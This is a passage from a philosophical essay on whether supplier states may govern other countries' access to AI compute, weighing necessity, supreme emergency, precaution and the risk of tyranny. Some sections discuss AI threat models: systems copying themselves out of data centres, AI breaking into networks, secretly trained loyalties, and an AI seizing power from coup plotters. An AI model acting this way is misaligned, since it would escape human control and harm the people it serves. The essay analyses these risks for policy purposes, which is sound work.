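An American defender could ask for a case-by-case judgment, since the American contribution to the danger might be small if a foreign company built a dangerous system with its own chips and methods. This seems fair, and it helps in the case of the single run if the facts are right. It doesn't help defend a worldwide licensing system, because that system responds to the danger from frontier AI as a whole, and American companies have developed most frontier AI.

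A better reply is that forbidding the United States to stop a catastrophe because it helped cause it would punish people everywhere for American policy. Suppose a man carelessly sets fire to his field, the fire is spreading towards a village, and the only pump is in a neighbour's locked barn. He should pay for the barn door and for everything that burned, but forbidding him to break in would punish the villagers for his carelessness.

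The Commission accepted something close to this for distress, a related plea that covers an official who breaks a rule to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. It recognises that a state pleading distress may well have contributed to the situation, says that necessary life-saving measures should come first, and bars the plea only if the situation is actually "due" to that state's conduct. It deliberately chose stricter wording for necessity. The reply therefore probably fails as law, but it seems right as ethics, because fault affects what the man owes afterwards more than whether he may break down the door.

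The strict legal rule has some merit. If states could plead emergencies they had created, they could profit from creating them, as the United States would if its companies' race won it control of everyone else's chips. The man with the burning field gains nothing from breaking into the barn except the use of the pump. So the reply works best for measures that give the supplier state no advantage, such as halting one run and paying for the loss, and worst for a licensing system that keeps American developers ahead.

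The demand that supplier states restrain their own companies first also has a legal basis, because a government that hasn't tried this can't claim that interfering abroad is the only way to reduce the danger. Russia cut the planned seal kill on its own islands by 40 percent while it was keeping British ships away, though only after Britain asked it to. An American pause might not be enough by itself, but it would give the United States a much stronger plea of necessity than it has now, because the plea would cover only the danger that remained after the country had stopped adding to it.

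## Supreme emergency: when survival is said to override basic limits

A plea of necessity would probably fail if stopping a dangerous training run in another country meant shutting down machines that its hospitals also use. A defender of the emergency argument may find this absurd if the alternative is everyone's death.

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, gives the best-known argument that survival can override basic moral limits. He claims that British leaders could justify bombing German civilians during part of the Second World War, even though the bombing was murder. If survival can override the ban on killing innocent people, it can presumably also override a government's right to be consulted about AI chips.

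### How near and how terrible

Winston Churchill called Britain's position a "supreme emergency" in 1939, before the Allied armies had fought a battle. Walzer borrows the phrase but thinks Churchill used it too early. Because leaders at war nearly always claim to face a crisis, Walzer requires a danger to pass two tests. It must be close, because nobody may attack the innocent while other ways of winning remain. It must also be far worse than ordinary defeat, which may mean only a lost province, an indemnity or humiliated leaders. Nazism is his model of a danger terrible enough.

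Walzer is less sure why a community may kill innocent people to survive, since most people think it wrong for a person to kill a bystander to save their own life. In *Emergency ethics*, a lecture at the US Air Force Academy, Walzer (1988) answered that a community joins the living to the dead and the unborn, so its destruction is a loss "greater than any we can imagine, except for the destruction of humanity itself". Some people fear that AI could destroy humanity, and there is little doubt that this outcome would be terrible enough to count as a supreme emergency.

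### The bombing of German cities

Late in 1940 the British government told its bomber crews to aim at the centres of German cities. The crews could hardly have hit anything smaller. A study the next year found that about two-thirds of the aircraft attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. By early 1942 the crews had orders to aim at built-up areas rather than docks or factories. The bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

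Walzer thinks a leader could defend bombing German cities only between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942, when German armies were winning everywhere and Britain had no other way to strike Germany. Even then, nobody could know that the bombing would work. A leader had to "wager" a definite crime against an immeasurable evil, after taking the best advice available and looking for alternatives. By July 1942 Churchill was saying that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other possibilities. The raids went on for almost three more years, and most of the victims died after the emergency had passed.

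Defenders of the later raids said the bombing shortened the war and saved lives overall. American leaders said much the same about Hiroshima, arguing that an invasion of Japan would have killed vast numbers of people. Walzer replies that the Americans needed their planned invasion only because they insisted on unconditional surrender, so they were claiming a right to do one terrible thing because they would otherwise do another. A supplier state makes a similar mistake if, to justify controlling computing power, it cites the dangers of an AI race that it could slow by changing its own aims.

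In Walzer's view, a leader who acts in a real supreme emergency does what he must, but is still guilty of murder. After the war, the British government gave no peerage to Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, although it rewarded other well-known commanders. Walzer sees this as a clumsy way of admitting that the bombing was wrong, and thinks Churchill should have told the country plainly what had been done for its survival. The emergency therefore permits the leader to act without clearing him of guilt, and it gives him no authority over the people he harms, since no German family had a duty to stay at home and be bombed.

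Brian Orend, another writer on the ethics of war, would excuse the leader without calling the act right. He compares a country in a supreme emergency to a terrified man who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, answers that governments make such decisions in committees, with time to compare alternatives. His objection applies even more clearly to compute, because officials are not in fear for their lives when they draft a definition of chokepoint equipment.

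### Norway's iron ore

The philosopher Daniel Statman points out that people usually invoke supreme emergencies to justify harming members of the group that threatens them. The bombing fits this pattern, but most states affected by compute control threaten nobody. A less famous case from Walzer's book is a closer match for compute control.

In the winter of 1939–40, ships carried Swedish iron ore to Germany through the waters of neutral Norway. British planners thought that losing the ore would cripple the German war effort. Hitler agreed, telling a general that without it Germany would soon be fighting with wooden sticks. Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, wanted to lay mines along the route without Norway's consent. He argued that Britain was fighting for the rule of law and for small countries, including Norway, so those countries shouldn't restrict what Britain could do to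 defend them.

Supplier states could say the same to Barbados about chips. Walzer answers that a neutral country has the right to decide for itself whether it faces a danger. Its people may be "morally blind, or obtuse, or selfish", but this does not make them a resource for someone else's just cause. A supreme emergency could have overridden Norway's rights, but Britain was not yet in one and was trying to win quickly and easily.

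Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day, more in response to months of poorly hidden British planning than to the mines. Germany's ore supply was then safe for the rest of the war. The British also appear to have greatly overestimated what cutting it off would achieve. This failure is a reason to doubt confident predictions about what controlling a vital input will do, though it doesn't discredit every attempt at such control.

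Norway was not itself building what Britain feared. A country that hosts a dangerous training run is in a weaker position than Norway was, because it is exposing others to harm, not just declining to help prevent it. Walzer's defence of neutrality applies much better to Barbados, which has no such project, than to such a country.

### Who may use the plea?

C. A. J. Coady, an Australian philosopher, objects that Walzer grants this exemption only to states. Walzer rejects terrorism by non-state groups, but the bombing of German cities was terrorism too. Coady asks why, if a state may kill innocent people to survive, a stateless people, a huge corporation or a desperate individual may not. Yet the more widely the exemption applies, the less plausible it is that it covers only the rarest cases. Coady concludes that nobody should have it.

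Primoratz agrees about the bias and would let any people, with or without a state, use the plea. Others defend Walzer's attention to communities. Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, argues that Walzer values communities only because they matter so much to the individuals in them. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, argues that the exemption is narrow and fits the rest of Walzer's thought. Neither defence justifies limiting the exemption to powerful states.

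Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that enemies could also use it. It surely must, if it is a moral argument and not a privilege. Suppose Bangladesh had excellent evidence that an American company was about to finish a system that would kill everyone, and Washington would not act. The reasoning that lets the United States shut down a foreign training run would also let Bangladesh sabotage the American one. Anyone who accepts the American plea but rejects the Bangladeshi one needs to explain the difference by something other than who owns the chip designs.

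Waldron concludes that Walzer is thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints no longer work, rather than proposing a change to the laws of war. If Waldron is right, a government could invoke supreme emergency only to break the rules in an extreme case, and it would have to answer for doing so. It could not use the argument to claim a standing legal power over compute.

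### Must the danger threaten everyone?

Statman notes that supreme emergency is usually about a threat to a particular community, not just to a large number of unconnected people. Walzer accepts that a threat to one community is enough, though with "hesitation and worry". The philosopher Per Sandin shows why the worry is justified. Suppose a small community can save itself only by causing a larger number of deaths, spread so thinly across the world that no other community is in danger. If the survival of communities is what counts, the small community may cause those deaths, which is hard to believe. Human extinction doesn't raise this problem, because saving everyone doesn't favour one people over another, but the problem returns when a supplier state acts to protect only itself.

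Primoratz proposes a stricter standard than Walzer's and calls it "moral disaster". Under this standard, deliberately killing civilians could be justified only to prevent the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. A state's loss of independence would not be enough. Nor would enslavement, because enslaved people can still hope to be freed. There must also be very strong reasons to believe that the killing will prevent the disaster and that nothing else will. Primoratz thinks the British bombing was indefensible from the start.

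Stephen Nathanson, who like Coady wants no exemption, warns that people will see any frightening threat as a supreme emergency, as he thinks many Americans did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any rule, and that this matters less the more harm keeping the rule would do. It would be strange to tell a people facing extermination that they must accept it in case others misuse the exception. This reply is good when extermination really is at hand, but poor for everyday chip policy, where the temptation to exaggerate is strong and keeping the rule does much less harm.

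### Dangers without an enemy

Walzer wrote about enemies who meant to do harm, whereas an AI company presumably doesn't want to kill anyone. Sandin asks whether Walzer's argument also covers dangers that nobody intends. In Sandin's example, poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly new flu is about to spread from them to the rest of the world. The farmers don't know this, and there is no time to explain. The only way to stop the pandemic is to isolate them by force or make them take drugs that sometimes kill.

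Sandin thinks Walzer's reasoning extends to this case, because a virus can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. But he doubts that the reasoning is sound in either case, partly for a practical reason. Walzer forbids a remedy that would cause an even worse disaster, but people in the chaos of an emergency are badly placed to tell whether theirs will. A government about to disable a nuclear-armed rival's data centres should take this problem seriously.

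A company that keeps training a dangerous system after seeing good evidence of the danger is like a factory owner who ignores a report that his boiler is about to explode. He is neither an aggressor nor an innocent farmer. Shutting off the boiler is justified even if he means no harm, but his carelessness isn't a reason to ration fuel to every other factory in the country.

### Does a lesser wrong need a lesser emergency?

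Governing a country's access to chips without its consent is a much smaller wrong than burning its cities. Walzer allows for differences like this. In a preface added in 2006, he finds the embargo, inspections and no-fly zones used against Iraq after 1991 much easier to justify than a war, and says his arguments against preventive war don't apply to them. He concedes that the embargo affected food and medicine, and he wants such measures to be "the common work of a group of nations".

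A supplier state may not need to face a danger as terrible as Nazism to justify withholding chips. If an AI system could help criminals kill a few thousand people, that might be a good reason to block a shipment, though it could never be a reason to bomb a city.

The requirement that the danger be near is harder to relax. It exists because a government facing a more distant danger has time to try something else. When the wrong is acting without consent, the obvious alternative is to ask for consent. A government with two years to spare can do that, even if the measure it plans is mild.

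The danger from AI is also a forecast. A German victory was still a forecast in 1940, but German armies had taken France and people had seen what Nazi rule was like, whereas nobody has seen an AI system destroy a society. Walzer doesn't require certainty, and he declines to put numbers on Britain's chances, but he says the bombing was easier to justify the more certain a German victory looked without it. Likewise, the case for controlling compute is weaker the less certain an AI disaster looks without that control.

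### Forty-eight hours, or ten years

Suppose a company abroad will finish training an AI system in 48 hours. There is good evidence that the system will escape and could kill millions of people, and the company's government refuses to step in.

The danger is terrible enough for a supreme emergency, but whether it is near is less obvious than the deadline suggests, because finishing a training run does not itself kill anyone. Nearness depends on when the last chance to prevent the harm will pass. If the company will spend six months testing the system in a sealed facility, there is still time to persuade the company. But if the system could copy itself out of the data centre as soon as it is trained, the last chance will pass in two days, and the danger is near.

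Supreme emergency could then permit the supplier state to shut down the machines even though hospitals share them, which necessity would not permit. The state should warn the hospitals and restore their service as soon as the run is safe. On Walzer's view, compensation wouldn't be enough, because the state would also have to admit that it had wronged the patients.

Two days is little time to check a whistleblower's documents. Walzer would let the state take the gamble after getting the best advice it could, while Primoratz would want much stronger evidence before anyone gambled with innocent lives. Primoratz's rule is about deliberate killing, and the patients' deaths would be a side effect, but his reason for it still carries weight. Walzer's looser standard seems reasonable if the shutdown will only cost a company money, but Primoratz's seems better if patients may die.

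Suppose there is a ten percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. Nothing could be more terrible, but the danger is not imminent. Spread evenly, the risk is about one percent a year, or one in 17,000 in any 48 hours. It probably wouldn't be spread evenly, and if most of it comes later, as systems become more capable, the present looks even less like 1940.

A defender can reply that the last chance to prevent a catastrophe may come long before the catastrophe itself. Chip controls are likely to work for only some years, so a government that waits until the catastrophe is near may have nothing left to control. Walzer's account of when a country may strike first gives this reply some support. He asks whether waiting would greatly magnify the risk, but also whether someone clearly intends harm and is actively preparing to inflict it. Before Israel struck in June 1967,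 Egypt had massed its army in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president had announced that the goal of any war would be Israel's destruction. A general forecast about AI, by contrast, does not identify any particular project that is about to cause harm.

Even without that requirement, a window that closes over several years leaves time to seek agreement. A supplier state can't claim at the start that this is its last chance, though it could later if it had tried hard to reach agreement and met only refusals. Whether a small chance of an enormous loss justifies control anyway is a question about precaution.

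### A catastrophe or a lost lead

Suppose, finally, that American intelligence agencies report that China will overtake the United States in AI within a year. A year is soon enough to count as imminent, but it is unclear exactly what the disaster would be.

Extinction would kill Chinese and American people alike, and it would be equally bad whichever country's company caused it. A Chinese lead in AI, however, would be a loss for the United States and a gain for China. A government that fears extinction should want every dangerous project to stop, including its own, while a government that fears losing its lead needs only its rival's projects to stop.

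Britain and its allies once fought a long war over a similar fear, that France would dominate the continent. In 1700 Spain had offered its throne to a grandson of Louis XIV, the expansionist king of France, and Louis refused to rule out a union of the two kingdoms. The Swiss jurist Vattel, who modelled his rules for preventive war on this case, still concluded that the allies had been too suspicious. Walzer thinks that a neighbour's growing power does not even begin to justify war. Britain could have drawn closer to Austria and waited to see what Louis did. Chip controls need less justification than war, but a rival's lead alone is not a supreme emergency.

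Recent arguments for denying chips to China often treat the two fears as one. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also urged Washington to keep powerful chips and the machines that make them out of China, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese customers from using foreign data centres remotely. Slowing the industry is a response to a danger that everyone shares, while denying chips to one country mostly affects who is ahead.

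Keeping chips from China could help prevent a catastrophe by lengthening the American lead, since a country with a long lead can pause without being overtaken. But this works only if the United States then pauses. If it goes on training at full speed, it will have protected its advantage and done little to prevent the catastrophe.

China's commerce ministry replied that the essay confirmed an American drive for "technological hegemony". As Stan points out, this reply treats a chief executive's essay as American policy. It also doesn't address whether the danger is real. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made a better objection in the state-run *Global Times*. He said Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, but also wants to hold China back and widen the American lead. These aims are compatible, since rivals sometimes negotiate limits while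 competing. Still, Beijing has little reason to trust an appeal to common survival when the plan would leave it permanently behind.

A defender can answer that domination by an autocracy would itself be a catastrophe. This is a strong reply, and Walzer supports it more than his remarks on growing power might suggest. He feared Nazism partly as a way of ruling, and he counts the survival and freedom of political communities among the highest values of international society. Primoratz excludes enslavement from his category of moral disasters partly because it can end. But Amodei worries that an autocracy with powerful AI could repress its people permanently, and if he is right, that reason for excluding it no longer holds.

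The defender still has to show that a Chinese lead would bring such domination. Walzer would allow force short of war against a brutal regime that has been aggressive or murderous before and may be so again. Whether China's government fits that description is debatable, but the answer depends on what it has done and is likely to do. Its progress in AI shows only what it might become able to do. Even a good case for containing China would not settle what the Netherlands or Nigeria must accept.

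Discussing nuclear weapons, Walzer wrote that no country can be expected to tolerate new technology that leaves it "at the mercy of a great power" with threatening aims. American officials could cite this argument against China, but Chinese or Indian officials could also cite it against a system in which Washington decides who gets computing power. A coalition could answer India's objection, though not China's, if it refused chips to a dangerous autocracy and sold them freely to everyone else. It could not answer either objection if it made every country's access depend on its permission.

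## Precaution: acting before there is proof

Many companies kept using asbestos for decades because scientists had not yet proved that it caused lung disease. The proof came too late for many people who had breathed in the fibres. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, failures like this are a main reason people began to demand precaution.

A supplier state that pleads necessity must show that the peril is close and that the evidence clearly establishes it. Precaution doesn't require the peril to be close, and it accepts weaker evidence. Someone who sees a ten percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years has a weak plea of necessity and no supreme emergency yet, but can still appeal to precaution. Hungary could have done the same when the International Court of Justice found its fears for Budapest's water too distant and uncertain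 to support a plea of necessity. But possible catastrophes are far more common than imminent ones, so anyone arguing from precaution needs some other way to decide which of them justify action, and what action.

### A weak rule and a strong one

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that when the environment faces threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

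This is a weak rule because it only excludes one bad argument. Extended from the environment to AI, it would bar an official from arguing that limits on training must wait for proof that an AI system can kill millions of people. But the rule doesn't specify which limits to choose, and it gives no state power over another. Its requirement that states apply precaution "according to their capabilities" concerns how much each state should do.

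In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement. It calls for precautionary measures even when the science of cause and effect is incomplete, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that this version also applies to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

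Shifting the burden of proof means that an AI company must show that its next model meets some agreed standard of safety, not that it must prove with certainty that the model is safe. This can bring out useful information, because the company has to look for problems. It may prefer not to look if its product counts as safe until someone shows otherwise.

A supplier state should be careful about quoting the Wingspread Statement, though. The burden of proof would fall first on the companies that train the most powerful models, most of which are American. It would then fall on the supplier state itself, because governing the world's compute might also do great harm. Under the statement, the process must also be "open, informed and democratic" and include the people whom the decision may affect, so a state that cites the principle to act without consulting affected states violates part of it.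 Inclusion is weaker than consent, but it is close to what Barbados asked for at the United Nations.

Critics argue that the weak version is trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version contradicts itself. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The charge of triviality is easier to answer, because regulators and companies have often treated a lack of proof as a reason to wait, as they did with asbestos.

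### When the worst case should decide

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a version of the principle between the weak and strong ones. He began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. Suppose one investment will pay either 7 or 6, and another will pay either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first because its worst payout is higher, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of paying 15. Gardiner therefore borrowed some conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls to limit when the rule applies. It makes sense when nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes, when the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and when the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. The threats must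 also be realistic, not just imaginable. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

An AI catastrophe is probably realistic enough for a precautionary argument. AI systems have already taken over a hardened test network and broken into a government's data portal, so a worse incident is plausible, though both incidents fall far short of extinction.

The condition about probabilities also seems to hold. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and the survey that Scher and colleagues cite collected researchers' opinions. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions AI as a possible case of uncertainty in which nobody can assign probabilities, though it describes serious problems with using maximin even then. But a defender who relies on this condition cannot also use arguments that start from a probability, such as The New Republic's appeal to a 5 percent chance of extermination.

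*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on a wish to avoid risk rather than on missing probabilities. A cautious person may give the worst case extra weight even when she knows the odds. But she needn't give it all the weight, so she also has to consider the precaution's downsides.

The condition that there is little to lose should apply to the people who would bear the loss. A family that insures its house pays the premium itself, but if the United States controls Nigeria's access to compute, American officials make the decision and Nigerians bear much of the loss. It therefore isn't enough that the officials care little about what Nigeria might have built. The people affected would lose little if every large data centre had to register, but they could lose a great deal if advanced training were halted for decades.

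Uncontrolled AI could end in an unacceptable outcome, but this is a reason for control only if control is safe. In Steel's summary of the precautionary rule, the precaution must ensure that the catastrophe won't happen. Controlling compute can't guarantee this, because better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips that a dangerous system needs.

If control might fail, its worst outcome is that people pay for it and the catastrophe happens anyway, which is slightly worse than the catastrophe alone. Maximin then recommends leaving compute alone. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found the same result in a much smaller case. A lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will work. If the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5, the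 possible losses are these:

| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because 12 is a smaller loss than 17. Hansson accepts this and thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice. Other writers prefer minimax regret, which compares options by how much worse each could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances. Adding the iron acetate can be at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can be 7 worse than adding it, so minimax regret favors treating the lake.

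Minimax regret suits the supplier states better. Failing to control compute when control would have prevented extinction is about as regrettable as a choice can be, while some needless licensing is a small regret. But if AI would have been harmless and the licensing system became the basis of a permanent tyranny, imposing control would be an enormous regret too.

Steel objects that Gardiner's rule covers only easy cases, since almost any sensible rule will require a cheap precaution that is certain to prevent a disaster. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, denying that any single rule can capture precaution, and offers a handful of practices from navigation instead. Compute control is a hard case because it is expensive, uncertain and possibly dangerous, so Gardiner's rule does not decide it.

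### Every option carries a risk

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle contradicts itself. Sunstein, an American legal scholar, says it leads in no direction at all, rather than in a bad one, because regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create risks. A government that leaves compute alone may allow someone to build a dangerous system. If it takes control, a later government may abuse the power. If it takes partial control, it may push China into building its own chips and lose its influence over what happens next. A rule against creating any risk of serious harm forbids all three policies.

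Sunstein argues that the principle still seems to give guidance because people look at some of the risks and overlook others. They may focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, or study one danger and miss the remedy's other effects. People can also use the principle strategically. European farmers have invoked precaution against American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops. An American AI company has a similar interest in precautions that fall mainly on its Chinese competitors.

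One reply to Sunstein is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that the measures were mostly minor and easy to reverse. One was a warning label on American products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener. The reply works well for measures like this but less well for compute, because acting and not acting both carry severe dangers and a worldwide system of control might be very hard to dismantle.

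Sandin has suggested another solution, which is to judge a precaution only against the danger at issue. On this view, giving antibiotics before an operation is precautionary because it guards against infection, whether or not heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this, and he seems right to, because resistant bacteria are a real harm of the practice and ignoring them makes the decision simpler without making it better. Anyone who defends compute control by discussing only what uncontrolled AI might do similarly ignores the harm that control itself might do.

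Steel points out that imposing a regulation is an action, and that the government has caused any harm that results. So a government's duty not to cause harm doesn't help the case for precaution, even if it is stronger than the duty to do good. Applied to compute, the distinction between the two duties would count against a supplier state that hurts Nigeria to prevent somebody else's disaster.

Steel's answer is a more exact form of proportionality with two parts, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency favours the cheaper of the consistent precautions. Steel gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. Precaution could not justify the invasion if every version of the principle that recommended it also recommended against it.

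To use the test, one picks the harm to avoid, then sets the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. For compute, the harm might be any permanent global catastrophe, including a tyranny that never ends. If a danger only has to be scientifically plausible, then training the most powerful models meets the standard, and the principle calls for stopping it. But a system that lets one government cut off everyone else's AI also meets the standard, since a later leader might plausibly use it to dominate the world. The principle therefore both recommends and forbids such control.

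There are at least two ways to fix this. One is to raise the standard of evidence and require direct evidence about a particular project, such as tests in which a half-trained system tried to copy itself out of its data centre. Stopping that one run would create no comparable danger, so the advice would be consistent, but it would no longer support licensing everybody. Another is to keep the standard low but require several governments with different interests to agree before anyone loses access to compute. No single leader could then turn the system against the world. Tyranny would still be possible, but only if rival governments conspired. Steel's test therefore counts most heavily against control by one government, which is also the kind of control that a government in a hurry would find easiest to set up.

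### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for worldwide preventive control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and that it could not undo the invention if it did.

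Nuclear weapons show what he means. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, governments could not have controlled such common materials, and a few people in every million would have been enough to destroy many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something forbidden, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate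 when their security is at stake. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy everything if they could. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Some vulnerabilities arise because a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something disastrous, rather than because of a madman. Bostrom gives the example of a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take bigger risks. Surveillance of ordinary citizens does little against this danger. The world needs some means of restraining the racers, but two of the most likely racers, the United States and China, are among the states that would run the controls in the proposal by Scher and colleagues.

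Bostrom considers restricting access to materials and equipment, as compute control does. This works well for some dangers but not at all when the ingredients are everywhere. For now, advanced chips are more like enriched uranium than glass, but they will become more like glass if the computing needed for a given system keeps falling threefold a year. Bostrom also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories need not own the machines. Renting out computing power through a few monitored data centres would be similar, and would restrict users much less than refusing to supply them.

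His most important argument for the supplier states is that waiting until a danger is plain may leave too little time to build the institutions it requires. Both superpowers accepted that the threat of nuclear war was real and lived in fear of it for decades, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiations take years, but people might need protection within days of seeing a danger, or even before they stop denying it. This answers the demand for imminence much better than anything in Walzer's account.

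Precaution does support preparing early, which is different from taking control early. Bostrom himself discusses building a surveillance capacity and leaving most of it unused. Supplier states could likewise train inspectors, build chips that report their location, and agree on a procedure for stopping a dangerous training run, without first deciding who may train ordinary models.

Bostrom comes close to the emergency argument in one passage. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everybody else in a sufficiently dire emergency. In context, he is describing what would be enough to prevent devastation, though the passage sounds like an endorsement of American control when read alone. He has just said that the necessary capacity need not rely only on legitimate means. He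 leaves open whether a superpower may do this and whether anyone would have to obey it.

Bostrom also acknowledges the dangers of a world government, which a special interest group or a pernicious ideology might capture and then never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. His most vivid example is a surveillance system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom calls a system of this kind, built in advance and kept on standby, "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He says that his argument is a reason for stronger global control, that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and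 that he hasn't weighed it against the reasons on the other side.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, there is less reason for control, which would still be just as dangerous.

### Catastrophe on both sides

The economist Bryan Caplan took up those dangers in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last, partly because their founders died and less committed leaders replaced them, and partly because they had freer and richer neighbours. Citizens could see that people elsewhere lived better, and rulers had to keep up with foreign armies. Caplan worried that technology could help a regime manage its successions, and that a world government would have no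 neighbours. He guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

A licensing system for compute, though not a world government, could let one state or a small group of states decide who else may have the most capable AI, and with it much of the military and economic strength that keeps other countries independent.

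AI could also make it easier to seize power inside the supplier state, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Overthrowing a government has always required help from many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, but AI systems that do their work might not refuse. The three warn about AI that is openly loyal to a leader, loyalties secretly trained into a system, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful models. Compute control would make exclusive access more likely by design if it left one government and a few licensed companies as the only users.

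This would matter even to someone who cares only about AI systems escaping human control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about the report, argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take the power for itself. A control system that made coups easier could therefore help cause the loss of human control it was meant to prevent.

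The danger of tyranny can also be a reason for control. Keeping chips away from an autocracy might prevent the permanent repression that Amodei fears. Bostrom makes the related point that a careful system built by well-meaning people in a calm period might prevent a much worse one built by frightened people in a crisis. The relevant test is whether control makes lasting tyranny more likely overall than it would be without control. The answer depends a great deal on who holds the power and whether anyone can stop them from misusing it.

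### Weighing the two dangers

The comparison is easier to follow with symbols. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without control, r the share of that chance which control removes, and L1 the size of the loss. Let q be the chance that control leads to grave misuse at some point during its life, L2 the size of that loss, and c the cost that control is certain to impose. Control is worth having, on this reckoning, if

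p × r × L1 > q × L2 + c

Suppose that p is 2 percent and control removes a quarter of the danger, so r is 0.25. Let extinction count as a loss of 100 and a lasting tyranny as a loss of 60. Suppose also that the chance of misuse is 0.5 percent and that control is certain to cause a loss of 0.1. The left side is then 0.02 × 0.25 × 100 = 0.5 and the right side is 0.005 × 60 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the comparison narrowly favors control.

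If control removes only 15 percent of the danger, the left side falls to 0.3, which is too low to justify control. With the other figures unchanged, the two sides are equal when r is 0.2. Nobody knows whether compute controls would remove 15 percent of the danger or 25 percent, and the figure may change from year to year as algorithms improve.

The other figures matter just as much. With r back at 0.25, control also loses if the chance of misuse is above about two-thirds of one percent, or if a lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction. But if the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the left side rises to 2.5, and control wins unless the chance of misuse is above 4 percent. So people who disagree about compute control may share values and differ only about p, or agree about p and differ about how far they trust the government in charge.

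These invented numbers illustrate the shape of the problem but don't measure it. Hansson warns against treating the world like a casino where everybody knows the odds. Someone who accepts Gardiner's first condition, that there are no reliable probabilities, can't put much faith in a formula that needs two of them. The formula can still help identify which assumption a person's conclusion depends on. For example, anyone who says that extinction is so bad that control must be justified is considering L1 and ignoring q and r.

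The formula also treats the two dangers as separate, although a coup that relied on AI might increase the danger of losing control of the AI, which would lower r. The formula should also count only the misuse that state control of computing power adds. If that control prevented more tyranny than it caused, q × L2 would become a benefit.

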